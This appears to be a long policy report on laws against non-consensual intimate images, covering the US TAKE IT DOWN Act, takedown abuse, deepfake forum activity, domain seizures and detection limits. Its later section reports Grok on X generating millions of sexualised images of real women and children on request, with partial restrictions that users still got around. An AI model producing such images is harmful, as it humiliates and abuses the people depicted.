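Critics also worry about who enforces the Act. In a speech to Congress in 2025, Trump said, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". Pfefferkorn expects the FTC to be lenient with companies close to the administration, particularly X, and harder on others. Mary Anne Franks is president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns on behalf of victims of image-based sexual abuse, the people the Act is supposed to help. She told Feiner she feared the law would be a "paper tiger" against the worst companies and a weapon against unpopular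 ones, such as Wikipedia. No public case yet confirms either prediction.

Supporters put more weight on the harm that continues while an image stays online. Cruz told TIME that quick removal spares victims "repeated trauma". NCOSE, an anti-pornography organisation that advised the FTC on enforcement, wants more action against technology companies. It also supports the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who distribute them. Meta, Microsoft, Google, TikTok and Snap all supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and Meta said it had complied for months before the deadline. Franks suspects the companies accepted it so easily because they don't expect anyone to enforce it against them.

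Some victims' advocates worry that platforms will make inconsistent decisions and leave too many images up, according to Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law*. Omny Miranda Martone, who founded the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, expects that lawsuits will be needed to show how platforms decide.

Pfefferkorn herself sees large potential benefits. Victims have told researchers they fear an image will appear whenever somebody searches for their name, and she thinks a right to have images removed could ease that fear. She also accepts that relying on victims' requests may be the only way for a platform to tell a nonconsensual image from consensual pornography. But AI can produce new fakes faster than a person can report them.

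In *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law*, CDT's Branum (2025) argues that false requests would harm victims as well as lawful speech by making the system less trustworthy. She wants platforms to let people report an image without opening an account or looking at it again, and to protect consensual content when they review requests.

Congress could have given uploaders a right of appeal without prolonging victims' exposure, as long as images stayed down during the appeal. A penalty for false requests would deter some abuse, but it might also discourage a frightened victim who isn't sure what counts as consent from sending a valid request.

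### What false copyright notices suggest

No public data exist on false requests under the Act, so the closest evidence comes from copyright. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, analyzes a random sample drawn from more than 108 million copyright removal requests, most sent to Google's web search. In about one request in 25, the targeted material did not match the work the sender claimed to own. Nearly 30% of requests raised some doubt about their validity. A doubtful request is not necessarily false, and most of these came from automated systems, so the figures reflect careless requests more than malicious ones.

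People also abuse copyright notices deliberately. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a false notice that briefly suppressed an article about a search-marketing firm. Butler's newspaper opinion piece *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth* (2026) accuses politicians of using copyright notices to remove critical news from search results. In its *Transparency Report Update* (2025), Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, complains that aggressive and automated notices fall hardest on bloggers, independent creators and small businesses. These examples don't show how often people misuse the system.

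Copyright law has more safeguards against this than the TAKE IT DOWN Act, as the free-speech group FIRE stresses. These are the main differences.

| | Copyright notices (DMCA) | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| Material | Any copyrighted work | Intimate images only |
| Sender's statement | Partly under penalty of perjury | Good-faith belief |
| Knowingly false notices | Sender can be liable for damages | No penalty in the Act |
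| Uploader's reply | Counter-notice; the platform generally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the sender sues | None required |
| If the platform doesn't act | It can lose its safe harbour, and the owner can sue | The FTC can seek penalties |

The safeguards may do less in practice than on paper. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* for the first half of 2025 lists 124,872 copyright reports about content the internet company hosted. Cloudflare acted on 54,357 and received four counter-notices or appeals. Either nearly all of those decisions were right, or most people whose material was removed did not know about the procedure, did not care enough to use it or did not want to risk a lawsuit. The many appeals against Meta's nudity decisions suggest that people contest removals when it is easy.

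Error rates for copyright notices shouldn't be applied to reports of intimate images. A film studio can send millions of notices automatically, and many of its errors come from matching the wrong material, whereas a woman who reports her own picture knows what it shows. The people most likely to abuse copyright notices, such as firms trying to hide a critical article, would also gain little from the new law, because it plainly doesn't cover an article without a nude picture.

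For consensual nudity, though, the risk of abuse could be higher than in copyright. A stalker or a competitor can report a performer's page without a sworn statement, and the platform has no reference copy to check. Large-scale abuse may come through intermediaries, because the Act lets authorised representatives submit requests. Pfefferkorn expects more companies to offer this service for a fee. If they are paid per image removed, they could repeat the careless mass reporting seen in the copyright system.

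### No duty to publish figures

Unlike NetzDG, the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require transparency reports. On the day enforcement began, Pfefferkorn asked platforms to publish figures voluntarily. The table lists the figures she requested and what outsiders could learn from them.

| Figure | Use |
|---|---|
| Requests received | How many people try the process |
| Shares granted and rejected as invalid | How readily a platform removes images |
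| Shares about adults, minors and people of unknown age | Whom the images show |
| Average time to removal | Speed once a platform accepts a request |
| Removals later reversed | A minimum number of wrongful removals |
| Number of different people whose images were reported | Whether a few people account for most requests |
| Names of companies acting as agents, and requests from each | The extent of mass reporting |

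She also asked platforms to explain their policies, including how they judge whether a request is valid, whether they allow appeals, what happens to accounts that attract repeated requests, and whether they remove sexually suggestive pictures that fall short of the legal definition. Another question is about double counting, since a nude selfie by a 16-year-old could fall under the Act, copyright law, the law on child sexual abuse material and the platform's own rules.

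No platform is known to have published figures on requests under the Act by early December 2026, although some companies' less prominent reports may contain them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) came out in March and mostly covers late 2025. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) came out six weeks after enforcement began, but it covers July to December 2025. Cloudflare already had a separate category for non-consensual explicit images before the deadline. It received 49 such reports in the first half of 2025 and acted on 15. Cloudflare, X and Reddit could add the new requests to their existing NCII counts without designing a new report.

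Ordinary delay explains part of the gap. The first half of 2026 included only six weeks of enforcement, and if Snap keeps to its schedule, it will not publish figures for the second half until June 2027. Pfefferkorn thought it reasonable to expect numbers by the end of 2026. The companies probably already have the numbers, because the FTC has told platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance and Orrick advises clients to record every request and their response.

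Even complete figures of this kind would not show how many valid requests a platform had rejected. NetzDG's reports had the same gap. Finding those mistakes would require outsiders to check a sample of rejected requests. The FTC could ask for such a check in an investigation, but independent researchers would need victims' consent to see the images.

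## Deepfake forums after the US law: did activity fall or move?

Even without figures from the platforms, outsiders can count posts on forums where people share sexual deepfakes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, uses data on three such sites from November 2024 to September 2025. In the middle of that period, on 28 April 2025, the House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had already indicated he would sign. A week later, on 5 May, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed. The researchers found no lasting decline on the other three sites, and most of their measures rose.

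### The closure of MrDeepfakes

In February 2018, Reddit banned a forum with over 90,000 subscribers who put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. MrDeepfakes launched a week later, and many of the forum's members moved there, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026).

Seven years later, the operators posted a notice saying that a "critical service provider" had cut them off permanently and that data loss made it impossible to continue (quoted in Michigan Public, *Major deepfake porn site shuts down*, 2025). Nobody has confirmed a link to the Act. The provider may have feared the new law, but the closure also followed an investigation by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, Der Spiegel and Bellingcat (Cole, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, 2026).

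### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a synthetic control because a simple before-and-after count would be misleading when a whole site can grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to deepfakes. Economists applied the same method to hate crimes in Germany, using countries where this study uses sections of a website.

The researchers began with weekly counts for the sections of each site where deepfakes appear. They call two of the sites Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. Website A has a forum for deepfakes of well-known people, and Website B lets users tag pictures as "AI-generated", "Fakes" or "Celebrities". On 4chan, the researchers used the Adult Requests board, where people ask others to find or make sexual images.

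Next, they looked for a weighted average of activity in the site's other pornographic sections that closely matched activity in the deepfake section before 28 April. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. They then applied the same weights to the other sections' later activity to predict deepfake activity for the next 23 weeks. The estimated effect in week t is the actual count minus the prediction, Y(t) − Σ wⱼXⱼ(t), where Y is the deepfake section's count, Xⱼ the count in comparison section j and wⱼ that section's weight.

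Suppose the best match is 60% of one section and 40% of another. If those sections later receive 1,000 and 500 posts in a week, the predicted count for the deepfake section is 800. If it actually receives 1,500, the estimated effect is 700 extra posts.

To test whether such a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if it were the one affected. They ranked the sections by how much worse the prediction became after 28 April. If the deepfake section ranks first out of 27, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

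The share column below multiplies the weekly gap by 23 and divides it by all the section's posts during the study.

| Section and measure | Average weekly gap | Share of section's posts | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfake forum: posts | +737 | 23% | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfake forum: newly active contributors | +111 | – | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 | 5% | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
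| Website B, "AI-generated": newly active contributors | +11 | – | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17 | 4% | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 | −6% | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, Adult Requests: posts | +3,294 | 15% | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

A newly active contributor is someone who had not posted for two months, so the figure includes returning members. The 4chan result is not significant at the usual 5% level, but with only ten boards to rank, the p-value could not have been lower than 0.100.

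The 4chan figure also includes replies. The researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts and classified 86.1% as requests for sexual deepfakes, often of girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. At about 12 posts per thread, 3,294 extra posts a week correspond to roughly 240 extra requests, if the share of requests among opening posts stayed constant.

### Did users move from MrDeepfakes?

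The timing does not fit neatly with the idea that users simply moved to other sites when MrDeepfakes closed. Activity on Website A's deepfake forum rose above its predicted level in mid-March, about seven weeks before the closure, so the closure cannot have started that rise. On Website B, the number of newly active contributors rose immediately, but posts dipped slightly until mid-June before climbing steeply for a month. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April after an incident, and requests there rose above their predicted level soon after it returned.

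Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the Website A analysis as if the change had come on 16 March, the deadline for sites to assess their risks under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap was similar, at 763 posts and 103 contributors a week. The rise is therefore less likely to depend on the choice of date, but the test doesn't identify its cause. Users may have anticipated the American law, or reacted to the British one or to something else.

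The size of the increase also suggests that displacement is only part of the explanation. MrDeepfakes had received 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors over seven years, an average of about 134 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that. MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average in its last months, and a post may contain one video on one site and dozens of pictures on another. Even so, people moving from MrDeepfakes would have had to post far more than before to account for the whole increase. The researchers counted accounts on each site but did not follow users between sites.

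Better AI tools are an obvious alternative explanation. A new image generator could increase deepfake posts without affecting the other pornographic sections, and the synthetic control estimate would wrongly include that increase in the effect of the law and the closure. Ranking the sections would not reveal the mistake, because the tool would not have increased posts in the comparison sections.

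The law may also have affected the comparison sections, because it covers real intimate images and Website B's comparison sections include "Voyeur" and "Upskirt". If the law discouraged posts there, it would have lowered the prediction and made the deepfake section's growth look larger than it was.

Website B's "AI-generated" tag is also an imperfect measure, because it is recent and can apply to pictures of people who do not exist. Some of its growth could come from users relabelling the same kind of picture, particularly as posts tagged "Celebrities" declined. Website A's figures are more reliable because it has a dedicated forum with rules about what belongs there.

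Despite these problems, the study is good evidence against a large drop in activity on the three sites. It is weaker evidence that the law or the closure caused the growth, and it cannot separate their effects because they came a week apart. It also does not cover private channels, so total activity online could have changed by more or less than these figures suggest.

### A legal signal without a working deadline

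The data end on 30 September 2025, almost eight months before platforms had to meet the 48-hour limit. The study therefore tests whether people stopped posting when Congress signalled that a law was coming and then made publication a crime, not whether faster removal reduces what people see. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign of removals on any of the sites, but no federal removal deadline applied yet.

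Knowing about the law does not seem to have been enough to deter people. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments from another 4chan board and 78,308 Reddit posts and comments, all from June to November 2025. Many members knew about the regulations but were unconcerned about them.

That could change as prosecutions become more visible. Cole reports that James Strahler, the first person convicted under the Act, received a 15-year sentence in September 2026. His crimes also included threats of violence, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone who only posts deepfakes can expect.

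### Why some hosts can ignore a deadline

A removal deadline works only if someone is willing to remove the image or can be made to. Website A has no formal process for requesting removal. It operates through several mirror sites, has records that point to Belize, uses multiple domain registrars, and changes the providers that direct visitors to it. Shortening the deadline from 48 hours to three would not help a victim whose picture is on the site.

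Some sites exist to publish the images the law prohibits. CFake, a site for fakes of famous women, invited upset celebrities to contact its operators. According to TechSpot, the operators then asked in the site's terms why a celebrity would feel disadvantaged when "practically every female celebrity in the world" was on the site too. If such a site removed everything that victims could validly report, it would have almost nothing left.

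Website B, by contrast, lists more than 700 performers, publishers and sites whose material it has agreed not to host, and generally seems to honour removal requests. 4chan also explains how to submit a request under the Act, but its threads disappear within days, often before anyone could process a request. The researchers could study old threads only because outside archives keep copies, and a victim would have to send each archive a separate request.

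Fines have limited force when the company has no assets in the country that imposes them. By October 2026, Ofcom had fined 11 providers a total of more than £7 million under the Online Safety Act, through 31 separate fines. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom's head of online safety, Griffiths (2026), reports that only two providers had paid. They paid £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of the early cases involved small overseas services, and Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay.

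4chan refused to pay £520,000 in Ofcom fines, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*. The fines were for failures over age checks, risk assessment and terms of service, not deepfakes. 4chan's lawyer, quoted in SCL's *Ofcom fines 4chan £450,000 for not protecting children*, said that the site operates only in the United States and breaks no law there. That argument would not help 4chan against the FTC, which can enforce the American deadline against a US business. Website A would be much harder for either Ofcom or the FTC to reach.

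### Cutting off services, money and visitors

MrDeepfakes shut down after losing one provider, which removed thousands of posts that victims would otherwise have had to get taken down individually. But the operators also blamed data loss, so a site with good backups might have survived by moving to another host. Pressure on providers is therefore effective against particular sites, but its effect on the whole trade is less certain.

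Activity also appeared to move after an earlier American law. In 2018, two large sex-advertising sites closed within weeks of Congress passing legislation against online sex trafficking. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research by Zeng, Danaher and Smith that found significant increases in advertisements and visitors at offshore sites within months.

Payment companies have less leverage over forums that charge nothing. On 4chan, people make deepfakes for strangers without any obvious payment. Commercial sites are more vulnerable to payment restrictions, but some have switched to cryptocurrency or other sources of income after mainstream companies withdrew. Earlier research found that such restrictions had limited deterrent effects.

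Removing a site from search results would not stop committed users, who already know the address. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro doubt it would deter them much, since illegal markets have grown on the dark web despite being hard to find. Removal from search results could still help a victim whose pictures appear when people search for her name, but it would help less with Website A's deepfake forum, which only account holders can see.

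Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies, advertisers or internet providers cut off a site, but only while the site is breaking its duties. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) explains that the regulator cannot seek a block over an unpaid fine alone or shut a site down worldwide. A site can also escape an order by blocking British visitors, then readmit them later. Griffiths wants orders that can cover such sites in advance and extend to mirror sites without another court hearing. Users can also get around a national block with a virtual private network, which hides their location, and Website B already encourages British visitors to use one.

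Another option is to put pressure on services that host AI tools. Medeiros and colleagues found 156 LoRA files targeting 141 female celebrities. These small add-ons train an image generator to reproduce a particular person, so people can still use them to make more pictures after one is deleted. Civitai, a large library of such files, has a policy on the likenesses of real people, which the researchers regard as proof that hosts can act effectively. But forum members also exchange files through short-lived storage services and private messaging apps, where a library's rules don't apply.

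### Seizing the domains

In June 2026 the US government seized CFake's two web addresses, the first domain seizure under the Act. French investigators had counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on the site, which received 4 million views a month.

The case began with a tip from Italian police. American investigators then shared evidence with France, where police arrested a suspected administrator in Nice and seized cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Investigators had interviewed a victim in February, about four months before the seizure, so an operation like this is too slow for a victim who needs a picture removed within a week.

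Seizing a domain redirects visitors but does not erase the site's files, so its operators can reopen at a new address. After the United States seized domains used by a Russian influence campaign in September 2024, twelve replacements appeared within a day, most with the old name and a different ending (DFRLab, *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures*, 2024). A deepfake site probably has fewer resources than that campaign, and arresting its administrator makes a quick return harder.

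In October, American and French authorities seized two more sites and arrested a suspected administrator (Johnson, 2026, *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites*). This case is weaker evidence about deepfakes because the sites also distributed child sexual abuse material, some of it apparently real video of girls recorded or stolen through social media.

In September, the Manhattan district attorney seized twelve domains that carried sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people. Ali (2026), in *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, says the office will watch for the sites to return under other addresses. The office relied on New York law and claims the power to act against any site that people can open in Manhattan. According to Greig (2026), in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, it declined to say whether it would make arrests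 and did not release the sites' names. Without the names, outside researchers cannot easily check whether any of the twelve have come back.

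## Grok's sexualised images on X, the UK's 48-hour duty and the limits of detection

The deepfake sites discussed so far mostly host images that people make elsewhere. In December 2025, X's owner, xAI, gave its chatbot Grok the ability to edit images, so people could both make and publish them on X. A user could reply to a photograph, ask Grok to alter it and get the result as a public post in the same thread. By late December, users were asking Grok in huge numbers to undress women and children or put them in bikinis.

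Requests for Grok images multiplied after 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

On 8 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. This reduced the volume of images, but Futurism noted that subscribers could still use Grok to undress people. About a week later, X said that the account would no longer produce "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Grok then did not respond to most bikini requests but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction applied to Grok's separate app and website, where people could make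 sexual images in private.

X presented the problem as misconduct by users. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Governments held the company responsible as well, and *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) describes their reaction. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations in January, and the European Commission opened a formal one under the DSA. In October, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the British investigation.

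### Four estimates of scale

Several groups tried to count the sexualised images, and their estimates range from 41% to 85% of everything Grok posted.

| Source | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% | 1.8 million in 9 days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million in 11 days |
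| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | – |
| Genevieve Oh, a researcher | Posts over 24 hours | Sexualised images | 85% | – |

Conger and colleagues took Grok's total output from an analytics company that collects posts on X. They used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH, a campaign group that studies online hate, classified its sample with the help of AI. It counted 12,995 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and used that count to estimate how many of the 4.6 million images Grok had made were sexualised.

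The gap between the two totals comes far more from their definitions than from sampling error, since a random sample of 20,000 gives a margin of error below one percentage point. The newspaper counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure, while CCDH counted anyone in a sexual pose, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. CCDH's definition would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. Neither definition required the person to be real or to object to the image, so neither total is a count of NCII.

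The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. AI Forensics' *Flash Report*, which used a collection of similar size, identified 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire after manually checking the pictures in which people appeared to be 18 or younger.

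Even the lowest total is far larger than those of earlier deepfake sites. At its peak in 2023, MrDeepfakes hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. Grok posted about 40 times that number of sexualised images of women in nine days, although a still picture of someone in a bikini is usually less explicit than a pornographic video.

### What continued after the restrictions

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, by Nicolò Fontana, Vahid Rahimzadeh and Savvas Zannettou of Delft University of Technology, covers the period after X had announced both restrictions. The researchers asked X for data under the DSA's researcher-access rules, and X refused. They then used ten accounts to sample Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Of about two million conversations, 51,477 contained an image Grok had generated, and the researchers could still retrieve the images in 50,041.

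The researchers used an AI model to compare the request, the original picture and the result in each conversation. The model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have explicitly asked Grok for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. One researcher reviewed these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations analysed. Excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%.

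Most of the confirmed requests asked for more revealing or sexualised clothing. About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. Private individuals made up 22.7% of targets, close to the shares for celebrities (23.9%) and content creators (25.1%). These shares are rough because the software classified the target's role correctly in only 52% of the cases the researchers checked. The researchers think the true share of private individuals may be higher.

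Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition than the January counts and had no data from before the restrictions, so they could not tell whether the rate had risen or fallen. Their 3% figure therefore does not show that abuse fell by more than 90% after January.

The estimated rate may also be somewhat too low. If 1% of the conversations that the automated screen did not flag were abusive, there were about 470 more cases, and the rate would be 4%. The researchers also had to exclude 1,436 conversations whose pictures had disappeared, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them. Even if all of these were abusive, the rate would be below 7%.

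The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the 170 who made more than one request accounted for 56% of the total. If X had suspended each user after the first confirmed case, and none had returned under another name, it would have prevented about 45% of the cases. A removal deadline applies to images, so a company can comply fully and still leave those accounts active.

### Why a removal deadline struggles here

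Before Grok, someone who wanted to make and share a sexual deepfake had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the fake and post it somewhere. With Grok, they could do all of this with a single reply on X. This almost eliminated the gap between making an image and publishing it, when the abuser might have given up or another company might have refused.

The public setting helps the victim in one respect. If a user requests the image in a reply to her post, she may get a notification within minutes and can report the image early, when a short deadline is most useful. But her followers can see it just as soon, and they are more likely than strangers to know her.

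Volume is a bigger obstacle. The newspaper estimated that Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. At that rate, Grok would have posted another 400,000 in the 48 hours X would have had to remove one of them, and 25,000 in three hours.

X might still have been able to handle the reports. If victims had reported 1% of the images, X would have received 2,000 reports a day. At two minutes each, handling them would have taken 67 hours, or between eight and nine full shifts. X could have met the deadline for every report while the other 99% of the images stayed up.

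Many of the images also fell outside the legal definitions. The American definition excludes ordinary bikini pictures. British law is broader because it treats parts of the body covered only by underwear or transparent clothing as exposed, but swimwear remains a difficult case. Of the requests that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 42% were for removing clothing or exposing more skin, and even those did not necessarily produce nudity. The deadline might therefore not apply to a humiliating picture, even if the woman shown in it reported it within minutes.

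### Refusing to make the image

Safeguards that block images at generation avoid most of these problems, because nobody has to find or report the image. They can also cover more kinds of image than the law does, as X's January rule on revealing clothing did. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the whole conversation, including the original photograph and the generated picture, before Grok posts the result. Keyword filters would miss many requests, because a change of outfit or pose can look innocent until someone applies it to a photograph of a real person.

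Their data give a rough idea of how many lawful requests such a check would block. The automated screen flagged 1,117 conversations that the human reviewer did not confirm, about 2.3% of all unconfirmed conversations. The check would also have refused the 57 people who said they were editing pictures of themselves. These errors matter less than wrongly removing a post, because the user loses no existing work or audience and can try a different request.

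The safeguard protects people only from the tool that has it. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes nearly 200 nudification programs built on open-source models. Many need only a photograph, so the user types no request that a filter could reject. The developers designed these programs to nudify people and have no reason to add safeguards. Ding and colleagues also cite a WIRED report that people had used mainstream chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, to put women in bikinis.

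The UK's new crime of making or supplying a nudification tool gives developers a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. That should encourage safeguards, but the offence covers only tools that a reasonable person would consider made or supplied for creating nudified images, so it may not cover a general-purpose chatbot.

The Online Safety Act also has a gap. According to Osborne Clarke, it does not cover chatbots that let people interact only with the chatbot itself, do not search multiple websites and do not generate pornography. Ministers can now extend the Act's duties to such services. Grok's public replies on X are easier to regulate, because other users can see them.

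### What detection software can find

Platforms use hash matching to find copies of images they already know about. Wiggin's *Ofcom publishes discussion paper on perceptual hashing technology* distinguishes cryptographic hashes, which identify exact matches, from perceptual ones. A cryptographic hash changes completely if anyone alters the file, so even resizing a picture prevents a match. A perceptual hash summarises what the picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar hashes.

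Suppose software compares images using 256-bit perceptual hashes and treats two images as a match when no more than 30 bits differ. A compressed or slightly resized copy will usually match, but a mirrored or tightly cropped one may not. Raising the limit finds more altered copies but also produces more false matches. If Grok has changed only a woman's clothes, the fake still has her face, pose and background, so software with a high limit might match it to the original photograph and block that too.

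StopNCII's shared list of hashes from victims works better for Grok's public images than for fakes in private groups, because the victim can save a copy from the thread. But StopNCII doesn't see the picture, so it can't check that a hash represents an intimate image. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* advises companies to have people check more of the matches if they use unverified hashes or set the software to catch as many copies as possible.

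A nudity classifier can find a fake that nobody has reported yet, which hash matching can't do. It estimates how likely an image is to contain nudity or sexual activity, so it needs no reference copy. On X, which allows consensual pornography, it would also flag a lot of lawful material. It would miss sexualised images of people who are still clothed.

A deepfake detector estimates whether software made or altered a file, using traces such as unnatural textures or inconsistent noise. New generators leave different traces, and a screenshot or heavy compression can destroy the traces in any image, so a detector that is accurate in laboratory tests may be less accurate on a social network. X hardly needs a detector for Grok's own pictures, because it can already tell them from users' uploads using its own data, but that information can be lost when somebody saves an image and posts it elsewhere.

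Knowing that a sexual image is fake also does little to reduce its harm. Labels like those India requires can stop viewers from believing that a politician made a speech, but a woman shown in a labelled fake nude is still humiliated. Ding and Suresh point out that many nudification tools already mark their output as fake, and cite a study in which labelling pornographic deepfakes as fictional did not make people consider them less wrong.

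None of these methods can establish consent, because the file contains no record of it. Child sexual abuse material is illegal regardless of consent, and companies can match uploads against databases of images the authorities have already identified as illegal. Images of adults are hard even for people to judge. In a test on 200 conversations, the Delft researchers sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate, whether it showed a real person, and whether the pictures before and after editing showed the same person.

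### A million uploads and 20,000 false alarms

Accurate software can still produce mostly false alarms when the material it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of sexual deepfakes and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. If a platform scans a million uploads and 1,000 are sexual deepfakes, the detector finds 950 of them and misses 50. It also flags 19,980 of the other 999,000 uploads, so only about one alarm in 22 is correct.

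If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alarm, reviewing all the alarms takes about 698 hours. To finish within 48 hours, the platform needs 44 people, each working two eight-hour shifts. To finish within three hours, it needs 233 people working at the same time. A platform that can't find enough reviewers could remove everything the software flags, but it would take down 21 other posts for every deepfake.

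The American and British deadlines start when a victim files a report, so neither law requires a platform to sort all these alarms in time. The deadlines still affect that work indirectly, because a platform with a small team and a short deadline has to take reviewers off the alarms whenever reports come in, and unreported deepfakes then wait longer.

A detector's alarms are much more reliable on reported images, because a far larger share of those images are abusive. If 500 out of 1,000 reported images are sexual deepfakes, the same detector correctly flags 475 of them and wrongly flags 10 others. It would probably do worse in practice, because many of the other reported images would be consensual nudes, which are harder to tell apart from deepfakes than holiday photographs are.

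The table applies the same detector to a million images at three levels of abuse. The second row uses the rate Fontana and colleagues found, and the third uses the newspaper's estimate for January, which covers a broader category of image.

| Images scanned | Share abusive | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary uploads | 0.1% | 950 | 19,980 | 5% |
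| Grok's images, February–March 2026 | 3% | 28,500 | 19,400 | 59% |
| Grok's images, January 2026 | 41% | 389,500 | 11,800 | 97% |

The second row is close to a result from a real platform, where the Delft team's screen was correct in 58% of the conversations it flagged. The screen was a general-purpose AI model that could read the whole conversation, so a detector that sees only the picture might do worse.

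X could have checked each picture before Grok posted it, and at January's rate of sexualised images, nearly every refusal would have been justified under a rule against them. The base-rate problem is a good reason for caution about scanning everything people upload, but it is a poor excuse for a company whose own tool produces the images, because the company can scan that tool's output separately.

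### The British duty in practice

The UK's 48-hour duty took effect almost six months after the peak of the Grok incident. Companies already have to meet the deadline, but Ofcom is still consulting on the accompanying code, so there is no agreed list of measures that it will accept as sufficient.

The duty also applies to search engines, which must stop showing a reported image in their results within 48 hours. That helps with old images that still come up in searches for the victim's name.

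Ministers can tighten the requirements for a valid report without a new Act. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) gives protection against misuse as one reason for this power and suggests that reports might turn out to need particular evidence or additional declarations. Requiring more evidence would make false reports harder to submit, but it would also slow down victims. Ministers can't use this power to change the 48-hour limit or the definition of an intimate image.

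Separately, Ofcom's codes have recommended since 30 September that certain services use hash matching to detect copies of intimate images. These services should use a database at least as good as StopNCII's, or show that another method works equally well. After a match, the company still has to judge whether the image is illegal.

Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) concentrates on pornographic sites and messaging services. By late October, the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two pornographic sites it did not name. Several of the 25 were introducing StopNCII's system. Several services had instead blocked visitors from the UK, which leaves a victim's images available everywhere else.

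The UK government wants one report from a victim to be enough for several platforms to remove an image and automatically delete any new upload. Part of the legal basis for this exists. Ministers must designate a registry, possibly the Revenge Porn Helpline, to give internet companies information about non-consensual intimate images, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. After an evaluation, they can add further rules, which according to Osborne Clarke could include fees for companies, duties to remove what is on the register and penalties of up to £3 million. Until ministers make those rules, a victim's report obliges only the company that receives it to act.

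### Copies and new fakes

These measures work much better against copies of an image than against new images of the same person. Suppose 20 people each use Grok to make a different fake from one woman's profile photograph, and each fake ends up on five sites. If she has to report every copy, she must file 100 reports. If all five sites use the same hash list, she only has to submit 20 hashes. If one site does not take part, she also has to send it 20 reports. If Grok had refused the requests, she would have had no fakes to report.

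Hash matching therefore helps a woman whose former partner keeps reposting the same photograph. It helps much less for someone whose harassers can make a new fake in seconds, because each fake needs its own hash and she has to see it first, however short the removal deadline is.

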